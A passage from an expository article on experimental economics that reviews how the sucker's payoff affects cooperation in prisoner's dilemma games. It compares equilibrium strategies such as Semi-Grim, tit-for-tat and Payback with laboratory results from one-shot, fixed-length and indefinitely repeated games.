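Breitmoser argues that many people follow a strategy called Semi-Grim. After a round in which only one player defected, both players using it choose at random, with the same probability of cooperating. He analysed about 37,000 choices by 748 subjects in 18 games from four experiments. On average, subjects cooperated about 90 percent of the time after both players had cooperated, 30 percent after only one had defected and 10 percent after both had defected.

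If both players use tit-for-tat, then after a round in which only one defects, the defector cooperates and the other player defects. In 13 of the 17 games with enough cooperation to test this, Breitmoser found no significant difference in how likely the two players were to cooperate next. In the other four, all from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, the defector was more likely to cooperate, as tit-for-tat implies.

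Players who randomise sometimes cooperate while their partner defects, so the equilibrium condition depends on S. This condition is the risk-dominance threshold. To see why, let q₂, q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities that the partner cooperates after a round with two, one or no cooperators. In Breitmoser's equilibrium, cooperating and defecting must be equally good for a player, whatever the partner does in the current round.

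If the partner cooperates, defecting earns T − R more now but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating next time from q₂ to q₁. If the partner defects, defecting earns P − S more now but lowers that chance from q₁ to q₀. Writing V for the value of having the partner cooperate rather than defect in a given round, the two conditions are

T − R = δ(q₂ − q₁)V and P − S = δ(q₁ − q₀)V.

To find V, compare defecting on a cooperator, which earns T, with cooperating with a defector, which earns S. Either way, exactly one player has cooperated, so the partner will cooperate next with the same probability, q₁. The only difference is the payoff in the current round, so V = T − S. Adding the two conditions and substituting this value gives

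q₂ − q₀ = (T − R + P − S) / (δ(T − S)).

The right side is the risk-dominance threshold divided by δ, which is why the equilibrium exists only if δ is at least the threshold.

The behaviour fits this equilibrium less well. With Andres's payoffs at S = 70, which normalise to the game with ℓ = 1 above, q₂ − q₁ and q₁ − q₀ should both be 0.44, as with probabilities of 1, 0.56 and 0.11. The actual cooperation rates were 0.81, 0.30 and 0.05, so people were less willing to cooperate after a one-sided defection than the equilibrium requires. At ℓ = 8 the equilibrium does not exist, yet people cooperated 28 percent of the time after a one-sided defection.

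The most robust version of the equilibrium also implies that people should cooperate less often after mutual cooperation as δ rises, but they cooperated more often. Breitmoser suggests that people choose among three versions of Semi-Grim. This assumption fits the data better but makes the theory harder to refute. He also suggests that people intuitively respond to defections this way in all games, but trust it enough to cooperate in the first round only where Semi-Grim is an equilibrium. If so, S mainly affects the first round even among people who randomise.

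Dal Bó and Fréchette reject the claim that most people randomise. In supergames after the fourth, they counted how often a subject's choices exactly matched one of five non-random strategies: unconditional cooperation and the four in the table of strategy shares. These account for 84 percent of play in supergames longer than one round and 79 percent in those longer than two.

These percentages are weaker evidence against Semi-Grim than they seem. Suppose everyone always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never cooperates after mutual defection, and cooperates with a probability of 0.3 after a one-sided defection. If both players make the same choice in round one, they repeat it until the supergame ends, and their choices match at least one of the five strategies. If only one cooperates at first, the pair usually settles into mutual cooperation or mutual defection within a round or two.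 About 80 percent of the choice sequences in such pairs would still match one of the five strategies exactly, however long the supergame lasted. If all subjects randomised in this way, their choices could therefore match the five strategies about as often as real subjects' choices did.

A stronger test would compare the same subject's choices after one-sided defections in several supergames. A Grim player would defect every time, while a Semi-Grim player would sometimes cooperate.

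### How a higher sucker's payoff weakens tit-for-tat

A player facing tit-for-tat can defect, cooperate alone for a round to win back the partner's cooperation, and then defect again. This earns T, S, T, S and so on. Steady cooperation is at least as good if

R + δR ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = g/(1 + ℓ).

Permanent defection must not earn more than cooperating either, so tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if δ is at least the larger of g/(1 + g) and g/(1 + ℓ). When the loss ℓ is smaller than the gain g, g/(1 + ℓ) is the larger, and raising S makes cooperation harder to sustain.

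For example, take Andres's payoffs (T = 100, R = 90, P = 80) at δ = 0.75. Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player earns an expected 360 points. Alternating earns

(100 + 0.75S)/(1 − 0.75²),

which is about 349 points if S = 70 and 362 if S = 78. Above S = 76.7, a player who is certain that the partner plays tit-for-tat does better by alternating. Alternating does not pay at either value of S in Andres's experiment, so his subjects had no reason to exploit tit-for-tat in this way.

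The same calculation shows why tit-for-tat is hardly ever a fully credible threat. After a partner defects once, a player can retaliate, which leads two tit-for-tat players to alternate between cooperating and defecting, or forgive and return to steady cooperation. At S = 70, forgiving earns more (360 against 349), so the player would rather not retaliate. At S = 78, retaliating earns more, but the original defection also earns more than cooperating, so the threat no longer deters it. The threat is both worth carrying out and enough to deter defection only at exactly S = 76.7.

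The harm from a very high S may be small in practice, because a player rarely knows that the partner plays tit-for-tat. At S = 78, alternating gains about 2 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat but loses about 21 if the partner plays Grim. A player who expects one of these two strategies would need to be about 90 percent sure of tit-for-tat for alternating to be worthwhile.

The available data show no sign of harm either. In the pooled data, one game with δ = 0.75 and g = 1 has a loss of only 0.25, so tit-for-tat requires a δ of at least 0.8. Yet first-round cooperation in that game was 59 percent, the highest of the four games with that δ and g. In the 2011 New York game with R = 32 and δ = 0.75, alternating against tit-for-tat earns 135 points and cooperating earns 128, but an estimated 23 percent of subjects played tit-for-tat.

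A low S can also be a problem for strategies that let a defector make amends. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Payback Time*, study one that they call Payback. After a one-sided defection, the defector cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. Two conditions must hold for this to be an equilibrium:

- Repaying must cost enough to deter the first defection, which requires δ ≥ g/(1 + ℓ).
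- The defector must prefer repaying now to putting it off, which requires δ ≥ ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

A higher S makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. With Andres's payoffs at δ = 0.75, Payback is an equilibrium if S is between 50 and 76.7. If S is below 50, a defector loses so much by repaying that they would rather defect again. If S is above 76.7, they lose too little for repayment to deter defection.

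### Taking turns

A higher S also makes it easier for two players to take turns defecting on each other. Suppose that both will defect for good if either misses a turn. The player whose turn it is to cooperate earns S now and T in the next round, and so on, instead of P in every round. Taking turns is sustainable if

S + δT ≥ P + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = ℓ/(1 + g).

The next table compares this with the other ways to sustain cooperation, using T = 100, R = 90 and P = 80. The middle columns show the lowest δ at which each is an equilibrium.

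| Strategy | S = 0 | S = 70 | S = 78 | Values of S that work at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | any below 80 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | up to 76.7 |
| Payback | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 50 to 76.7 |
| Semi-Grim | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 60 or more |
| Taking turns | none | 0.50 | 0.10 | 65 or more |

Taking turns could interfere with mutual cooperation, since players may fail to agree on which to aim for. At S = 78 and δ = 0.75, the player who defects first earns an expected 362 points from taking turns and the other earns 350, while both earn 360 from mutual cooperation. Each player would therefore prefer taking turns to mutual cooperation only if they could defect first.

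People seldom seem to take turns in the laboratory. Dal Bó designed his two payoff tables, both with T = 100 and S = 10, so that at δ = 0.5 taking turns is an equilibrium in one and mutual cooperation in the other. The next table shows the outcomes at that δ from the fourth supergame on.

| | R = 65, P = 35 | R = 75, P = 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ for mutual cooperation | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest δ for taking turns | 0.38 | 0.64 |
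| Both cooperated | 3% | 19% |
| Only one cooperated | 29% | 26% |
| Both defected | 68% | 56% |

Mutual cooperation was much more common where it was an equilibrium (p < 0.001). One-sided outcomes, in which exactly one player cooperated, were slightly but not significantly more common where taking turns was an equilibrium (p = 0.505). They were also no more frequent than chance would produce. In the first game, players cooperated about 17.5 percent of the time. If their choices had been unrelated, 3 percent of rounds would have ended in mutual cooperation and 29 percent in one-sided outcomes, the same as the actual figures.

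Dal Bó also measured alternation with an index that is 0 if all one-sided outcomes favour the same player and 100 if the players only take equal turns. It averaged 13 in the first game and 7 in the second, so there was at most a little more alternation where theory allows it. He gives two possible reasons why there was so little. First, subjects could not talk, which makes it hard to agree on who goes first, and they ignored a random number on a screen that they could have used to coordinate. Second, it is harder to work out that taking turns can be an equilibrium than that mutual cooperation can.

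Fréchette and Yuksel gave subjects a stronger incentive to take turns, using the payoff table in which doing so earns more on average than mutual cooperation. At their δ of 0.75, taking turns is an equilibrium but mutual cooperation is not. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation fell quickly after subjects switched to these payoffs. Subjects showed some signs of taking turns, but they cooperated too little overall to judge how common this was. There is no good evidence yet that a higher S reduces mutual cooperation by encouraging people to take turns, though nobody seems to have tested this by changing S alone.

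### Forgiveness and mistakes

Blonski and Spagnolo predict in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma* that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky. If so, a higher sucker's payoff should lead to milder punishments as well as more first-round cooperation.

Breitmoser's data fit this prediction only weakly. His regressions relate subjects' responses to how far δ is from the risk-dominance threshold. Predicted cooperation after a one-sided defection rises from 29 percent in the least favourable of his 18 games to 35 percent in the most favourable. After mutual defection, it rises from 4 to 15 percent. S, δ and the other payoffs all vary across these games, so the differences don't show the effect of S alone. In the two games that differ only in S, cooperation after a one-sided defection was almost the same (30 and 28 percent).

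Forgiveness matters more when players can defect by accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied this in a 2012 experiment with δ = 0.875. In four of their games, each choice had a one in eight chance of being reversed at random. Players saw their partner's action but not whether it was intended. Even if both players always try to cooperate, each earns S in about 11 percent of rounds, so S affects the value of cooperation throughout the supergame.

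Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8. S was therefore −2 in all the games, and a larger benefit lowered the gain and the loss equally. In the next table, lenient strategies wait for two or three defections before punishing, and forgiving strategies return to cooperation after punishing. Some strategies are both. The shares are sums of the original estimates. Bigoni and colleagues calculated the thresholds, which are the values of δ at which each strategy becomes risk dominant.

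| Benefit to partner | g and ℓ | First-round cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving | Threshold, tit-for-tat | Threshold, Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 54% | 18% | 31% | above 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 60% | 27% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 79% | 59% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 76% | 57% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Leniency was much more common in the three games with smaller losses. It is riskier when S is low, because a player who waits for a second defection earns S twice against someone who always defects. Forgiving strategies also became more common overall as losses shrank, though not at every step, as Blonski and Spagnolo would predict.

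Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber concluded that risk dominance predicts cooperation poorly when there are errors. Tit-for-tat is not risk dominant until the benefit reaches 5, but first-round cooperation increased most between 3 and 4. Bigoni and colleagues reply that tit-for-tat is the wrong strategy for this calculation. Payback becomes risk dominant between 3 and 4, where cooperation increased most.

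Payback has a clear advantage over Grim and tit-for-tat when errors happen. After a single error, two Grim players defect for the rest of the supergame, and two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another error stops them. Two Payback players return to cooperation after one round of repayment. With a benefit of 8, each player would expect to earn 39 units if both used Payback, 31 if both used tit-for-tat and 20 if both used Grim, compared with 48 without errors.

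However, the dispute about risk dominance depends on a difference of only 0.015, because at a benefit of 4 tit-for-tat needs a δ of 0.89 to be risk dominant and the actual δ was 0.875. SizeBAD calculated with tit-for-tat falls from above 1 at a benefit of 3 to 0.52 at 4 and 0.35 at 5. If cooperation depends on the degree of risk rather than on whether the threshold is met, tit-for-tat also predicts the largest increase in cooperation between 3 and 4. The results are therefore better evidence that risk still matters when there are errors than that people play Payback.

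Bigoni and colleagues also re-estimated the strategy shares with Payback on the list. Payback received between 7 and 17 percent in the six games, which include one with fewer errors and one with none. The share of tit-for-tat fell in every game, to zero in four of them. But when they used a short list of four strategies and replaced tit-for-tat with Payback, the fit hardly changed: it was slightly worse in three games and as good or better in the other three.

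Tit-for-tat and Payback are hard to tell apart because, in the round after a one-sided defection, both have the defector cooperate and the other player defect. They differ one round later, when tit-for-tat players swap moves again and Payback players both cooperate. Comparing how often pairs do each in that round would distinguish the strategies more directly than estimating their shares from whole supergames.

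## Comparison with single play and with a fixed number of rounds

Someone who plays the prisoner's dilemma once with a stranger and cares only about money should defect whatever the sucker's payoff is. The same is true in theory when two players know how many rounds they will play. If the sucker's payoff still affects cooperation in these games, its effect in indefinitely repeated games does not depend entirely on the chance of another round.

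In single play, S can matter only to people who value something besides their own earnings or who make mistakes. With a fixed number of rounds, every round but the last is followed by another, so a player who doubts that the partner will defect from the start can gain by cooperating early on. Doing so risks earning S, much as in an indefinitely repeated game.

### Single play

The largest test is *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with 1,993 participants in total. The two main experiments use eight payoff tables with R = 500, arranged in four pairs. The two tables in each pair differ only in S. In the first experiment, 162 Nottingham students and 160 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, played all eight games and saw no results until the end. In the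 second, 1,609 online workers each played only one game. The last three columns show how many cooperated.

| T | P | S | ℓ | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.37 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.37 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
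| 600 | 400 | 180 | 2.2 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 3.6 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 2.2 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 3.6 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Lowering S reduced cooperation by an average of 2, 3 and 1 percentage points in the three samples, and none of the twelve comparisons is statistically significant. Raising T from 600 to 800 reduced cooperation by 9 and 11 points in the two samples where people played all eight games, but made no difference in the sample where they played one. Only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection mattered in every sample. Cooperation was 5 to 10 points higher when that gain was 300 rather than 100.

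Gächter and colleagues suggest that the temptation payoff mattered only in the first study because people who see several payoff tables notice what changes between them. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021), did not include the one-game study and emphasized temptation. Neither version reports a significant effect of S, although participants in the first study saw S change as often as T.

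The estimates are fairly precise. The precision-weighted average of the regression results from the three samples is a drop in cooperation of about 2 points when S falls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5-point drop to roughly no change. But many choices were careless or random. Among those who played all eight games, between 37 and 43 percent cooperated at the lower S and defected at the higher one at least once, with the other payoffs unchanged. In the one-game study, most people expected their partner to choose whichever option was labeled A, even though A meant cooperation for some pairs and defection for others. Such carelessness makes every payoff seem to matter less than it does to people who pay attention.

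Gächter and colleagues explain the weak effect of S by arguing that it matters only to people who think their partner is likely to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway. The effect would also be small if some people have a taste for mutual cooperation. Suppose someone values mutual cooperation at 300 tokens more than it pays. With T = 600 and P = 200, this person gains 200 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 110 or 180 by cooperating with a defector, so they cooperate only if they think the probability that their partner will cooperate is at least 0.35 at the higher S or 0.47 at the lower one. Only people whose beliefs lie between those values should switch. With T = 800, the same person would defect at either S. If half the participants had this taste and their beliefs were spread evenly, lowering S would reduce average cooperation by about 3 points, close to the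 actual figure.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, Gächter and colleagues changed S by more. They had 62 students play a series of games for pounds, including two sets of three games that differ only in S.

| S | Cooperation, T = 12, R = 10.8, P = 4.8 | Cooperation, T = 12, R = 8.4, P = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| £4.60 | 65% | 53% |
| £2.40 | 68% | 56% |
| £0 | 55% | 60% |

Cooperation fell in one set and rose in the other, and no difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There was also no consistent evidence that people particularly avoid earning zero. Reducing S from £2.40 to zero lowered cooperation by 13 points in the first set and raised it by 4 in the second.

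### Strangers and fixed partners

These results conflict with the best-known summary of the older evidence. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared cooperation across 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, using three measures of the payoffs:

- RISK = (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector;
- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, the share of the temptation payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator;
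- EFF = (R − P)/R, the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that both lose if they defect.

Mengel found that RISK best explains differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while TEMPT best explains differences between games with a fixed number of rounds. On this evidence, the sucker's payoff matters more without repetition than with it. A working-paper version, *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2015), groups games in which people keep meeting new partners with the one-shot games. It also reports that fixed partners cooperate more than strangers only if risk is high and temptation is low. A plausible reason is that strangers already cooperate fairly often when risk is low, so having a fixed partner raises cooperation less.

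Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's 73 games between strangers. The table shows the estimated change in cooperation when RISK rises from 0 to 1, meaning that S falls from P to zero.

| Games included | Number | Change in cooperation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −26 points | 6 |
| Only T > R > P > S | 66 | −14 points | 7 |
| Also 2R > T + S | 36 | −5 points | 12 |
| T > R > P > S, but 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −18 points | 11 |

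Much of the effect thus depends on games that are not strict prisoner's dilemmas. In some of them S equals P, so a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. On the LSE's business blog, Mengel gives the example of the game show *Golden Balls*. A contestant whose opponent steals the jackpot gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect, and cooperation on the show is surprisingly high. In games where 2R ≤ T + S, a pair earns at least as much when one player defects on the other as when both cooperate. A higher S raises that total, which may attract people who care about joint earnings.

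The reanalysis weakens Mengel's conclusion but does not reverse it. With only 36 games, the estimate of −5 points has a confidence interval from about −30 to +20, which includes the original −26. The findings may also conflict because people in some of Mengel's games played repeatedly against changing partners and learned the results, so they could receive S and then stop cooperating. Participants in Gächter and colleagues' experiments could not respond to earlier results in this way.

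### Why different indices give different verdicts

Researchers who use different indices, such as RISK and the normalised loss ℓ, can disagree about the same choices because the indices divide the loss by different quantities. Two other common indices are "fear", (P − S)/(T − S), and the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967. The next table gives all four indices for some of the games above, along with the students' cooperation rates.

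| Game (R = 500) | RISK | ℓ | Fear | K-index | Students' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 600, P = 200, S = 90 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 49% |
| S falls to 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 45% |
| P rises to 400 and S to 180 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 38% |
| T rises to 800 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 36% |

In the third game, a person who cooperates with a defector loses 220 tokens instead of 110, but RISK is the same as in the first game because P has doubled too. A researcher using RISK would attribute the drop in cooperation from 49 to 38 percent to the smaller benefit of mutual cooperation and none of it to the loss. One using ℓ, which is six times as large in the third game, might attribute the drop to the loss instead. The fourth game has a lower fear index than the first, although the loss is the same, because the index has T in its denominator.

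The conclusion from Gächter and colleagues' preliminary experiment depends on which index is used. RISK has no significant effect on cooperation, but ℓ, the normalised loss, has a highly significant negative one. Two of the games show why. Both have T = £9.80, R = £5 and S = 0, but P is £0.20 in the first and £4.80 in the second. RISK equals 1 in both, as it must whenever S is zero, while ℓ rises from 0.04 in the first to 24 in the second. Cooperation was 76 percent in the first and 37 percent in the second. The higher P reduced the gain from mutual cooperation from £4.80 to £0.20 and increased the loss from cooperating with a defector from £0.20 to £4.80, so no index can show which change made people defect.

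RISK also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 20 points to every payoff in Andres's game with S = 0 would lower RISK from 1 to 0.8, though players would gain or lose the same amounts as before by switching between cooperation and defection. The normalised loss would stay at 8. Gächter and colleagues note that this makes RISK awkward for comparing studies with different show-up fees.

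These problems do not affect comparisons in which only S changes. The game with the lower S is then less favourable to cooperation on all four indices, and a researcher can test whether people cooperate less in it without using any of them.

### The early psychology experiments

Early psychologists seldom made such comparisons. In their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport and Albert Chammah used payoff tables in which S was always the negative of T, so the two could not change separately. Three of their games had R = 1 and P = −1:

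| T | S | g | ℓ | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −50 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0.02 |

The gain and the loss are equal in each game, so differences in cooperation between these games could come from greed, fear or both. Rapoport and Chammah also varied P and found more cooperation when it was lower, but a lower P reduces both the gain and the loss.

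The K-index equals one minus the risk-dominance threshold used in the modern theory, since dividing its top and bottom by R − P gives K = 1/(1 + g + ℓ). In an indefinitely repeated game, cooperation is therefore risk dominant if the chance that the game stops after each round, 1 − δ, is no greater than K. With Andres's payoffs and a 0.25 chance of stopping, cooperation was risk dominant at S = 70, where K is 0.33, but not at S = 0, where K is 0.10.

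K predicts cooperation in single play too. In Gächter and colleagues' main studies, a higher K went with significantly more cooperation in all three samples. Although K contains S, this result does not show that S mattered, because most of the variation in K among their games comes from P and T. The index could predict well even if people ignored S.

Single play tests these indices more fairly than most early experiments did. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), notes that the psychologists who ran those experiments often had pairs play hundreds of rounds, usually in one supergame. The effects of payoffs, habits and the partner's past behaviour are hard to separate in such long interactions.

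Gächter and colleagues review experiments with controlled payoff changes. The earliest of these to change S separately was by T. K. Ahn and colleagues and dates from 2001. They kept R and P fixed and combined a high or low T with a high or low S. Changes in T affected cooperation more than changes in S did. Subjects met new partners and saw the result of each game, and those results also influenced their later choices.

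Most of the other experiments in the review cannot isolate the effect of S. Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska, for example, held T, R and S constant and had each participant play 11 one-shot games with different values of P. Cooperation fell steadily as P rose, but a higher P raises both the gain and the loss. Engel and Zhurakhovska also measured loss aversion and risk aversion, and neither alone predicted who would cooperate.

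### A known last round

Embrey and colleagues used two payoff tables, both with R = 51 and P = 39, in supergames with a fixed length of four or eight rounds. Each subject played 20 or 30 supergames, all with the same payoffs and length.

To measure the risk of cooperating, they replaced the expected number of further rounds in SizeBAD with the actual number, which is H − 1 in a supergame of H rounds. In units of R − P, meeting a Grim player then makes cooperation worth H − 1 − g more than defection, and the formula becomes

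SizeBAD = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

A four-round supergame has three rounds after the first, the same as the expected number at δ = 0.75, so both versions of SizeBAD give the same value. But when the last round is known, Grim is never the best reply, because a player can always do better by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. In the four-round game, SizeBAD therefore only compares two simple plans and does not show which outcomes are equilibria.

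| T | S | g | ℓ | Rounds | SizeBAD | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | First-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 5 | 3 | 2.83 | 4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% |
| 87 | 5 | 3 | 2.83 | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% |
| 63 | 22 | 1 | 1.42 | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% |
| 63 | 22 | 1 | 1.42 | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% |

At each length, cooperation was much higher with the second table. But that table has both a lower T and a higher S, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sucker's payoff.

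The two middle rows provide indirect evidence about the effect of the sucker's payoff. Players in the eight-round game have twice as much to gain from cooperating with a Grim player as those in the four-round game (4 units against 2), and twice as much to lose from cooperating with a defector. If they ignored the loss, they should cooperate more in the eight-round game. But first-round cooperation was the same in both games in the early supergames, and the 12-point difference in the later ones is not significant. This suggests that the larger loss offset the larger gain, although each treatment had only three sessions.

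Embrey and colleagues also pooled five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. One more unit of ℓ lowered first-round cooperation by about 2 percentage points, and one more unit of g lowered it by 4. After they added SizeBAD to the regression, ℓ had no further effect, but g still lowered cooperation by 3 points. This fits Mengel's finding that temptation matters most when the number of rounds is fixed. The separate effects of g and ℓ are uncertain, though, because no two pooled treatments with the same length and g have different values of ℓ.

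S can also affect when cooperation ends. With experience, most subjects learned to cooperate until a planned round, or until someone defected, and to defect from then on. If a partner plans to defect from round six, a player who waits until round seven earns S in round six. That is 34 points less than the player would have earned by defecting in round six with the first payoff table, and 17 less with the second. A lower S should therefore make people stop cooperating earlier, even in pairs that began by cooperating.

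Simulations suggest that payoffs strongly influence how quickly this happens. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject in the most cooperative treatment learned, then simulated those subjects playing eight-round games with the less favourable payoffs. Cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 supergames. With the original payoffs, more than 80 percent could still be cooperating in the first round after long experience. The simulation changed T and S together, as the experiment did, so the share of the effect due to S is unknown.

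People cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last. Dal Bó found 21 percent cooperation in games of exactly four rounds and 38 percent in indefinitely repeated games with the same expected length. The sucker's payoff was the same in both, so the difference does not show whether people respond to it more strongly when the end is uncertain.

### How much of the effect comes from repetition

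Repetition may not be the reason S had a larger effect in Potsdam (29 points) than in single play (2 points), because Andres changed S far more. If people played Gächter and colleagues' eight main games with δ = 0.75, lowering S would raise SizeBAD by an average of only 0.06, compared with 0.47 in Potsdam. In the two sets of games from the preliminary experiment, lowering S from £4.60 to zero would raise SizeBAD by an average of 0.29.

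The next table shows how much cooperation would fall in these games if it responded to SizeBAD at the same rate as in Potsdam. The first prediction uses only the first Potsdam supergame, which is more like single play because subjects had no experience. The second uses all five supergames.

| Single-play experiment | Predicted drop, first-supergame rate | Predicted drop, rate over five supergames | Actual average drop |
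|---|---|---|---|
| Main studies | 2 points | 4 points | about 2 points |
| Preliminary experiment | 11 points | 18 points | 1.5 points |

The main studies cannot show whether S affects single play and repeated play differently, because they changed S too little to produce a large effect in either. The preliminary experiment is more informative. The drop in cooperation was well below both predictions, but its standard error is roughly 6 points, so only the 18-point prediction is clearly too high. People in single play therefore seem to respond less to S than experienced players of repeated games do. It is still unclear whether they also respond less than people in their first repeated game.

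Part of the effect in repeated games probably comes from playing many supergames rather than from the chance of another round with the same partner. The gap in Potsdam, for instance, widened with practice. An experimenter could test this by having people play single rounds against a series of new partners and showing them each result. If a low S discouraged cooperation more and more there too, experience alone could widen the gap.

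The simplest experiment still to be run would use Andres's two payoff tables for a single round. With 200 people playing each table once, as in Gächter and colleagues' second study, it would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point difference in cooperation. A version with exactly four rounds would show whether repetition is enough to make S matter, or whether the end also has to be uncertain.
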